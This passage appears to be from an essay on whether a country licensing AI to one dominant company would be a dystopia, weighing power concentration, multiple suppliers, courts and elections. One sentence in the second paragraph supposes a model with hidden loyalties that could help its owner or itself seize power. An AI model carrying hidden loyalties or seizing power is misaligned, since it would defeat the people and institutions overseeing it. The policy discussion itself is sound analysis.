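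Forethought adds "destroyers" to its model, meaning people who would ruin most of the future if they could. If one person in ten million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 people in power has a 0.1% chance of including one, while a group of a million has a chance of about 10%. At the rates Forethought considers likely, the best number of people in power falls to about 10,000. Forethought thinks a single person probably couldn't ruin most of the future, because others would see the danger and stop them.

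These dangers are a good reason not to give everyone unrestricted AI, but a country can restrict AI without having only one supplier. Several licensed companies could sell access to millions of customers and refuse to help any of them make weapons. The companies would still be under pressure to race, so the country would also need safety rules for all of them. 80,000 Hours points out that some precautions help with both kinds of danger. For example, checking a model for hidden loyalties makes it harder for either its owner or the model itself to seize power. 80,000 Hours also warns that a contest to become the sole winner could make people take greater risks than ordinary competition would.

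Having many suppliers would not guarantee freedom either. Medieval Europe had thousands of lords, but a serf was still unfree because the law tied him to one of them. Customers would need the right to switch suppliers and a way to take their records with them.

### What would move the verdict

Whether a fair-minded person would call the arrangement a dystopia depends partly on how they live now. Sargent judges a dystopia by comparison with the reader's own society, so the arrangement would more readily count as one in Norway than in North Korea. 80,000 Hours reports that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. For someone who is both poor and already under a dictator, a comfortable life under the arrangement might well be an improvement. They could still reasonably object if the arrangement was permanent,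 since their present ruler will eventually die.

High incomes and kind leaders should count only a little against calling this a dystopia, because both could disappear without warning. A lack of complaints should count even less. People in *Brave New World* don't complain because the state has shaped what they want, and the baker stays quiet for fear of losing the bookkeeping agent.

The arrangement would look much less like a dystopia if the company or the government sometimes lost a court case and obeyed the ruling, particularly a ruling that restored service to someone it disliked. The court would need technical advice from people who did not depend on the company. Elections would also be strong evidence against a dystopia if voters had recently replaced the officials who controlled the licensing office and the army had accepted the result.

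Even a small second supplier would matter, because it could serve people the dominant company had expelled. A licence that expired every few years would also matter, if the government had given it to someone else at least once. A promise that the monopoly was temporary would mean little without an end date and someone strong enough to enforce it.

The arrangement would be a risky monopoly that most people could live with if the company obeyed the courts, voters could change the rules, and people could leave. If all these protections had failed and no one could restore them, it would be a dystopia even if everyone in it was rich. Cases in between are harder to judge, and the order in which the protections failed would matter. A country with working courts could license another supplier if it lost its second one, but if the courts failed first, the second supplier might not last long.
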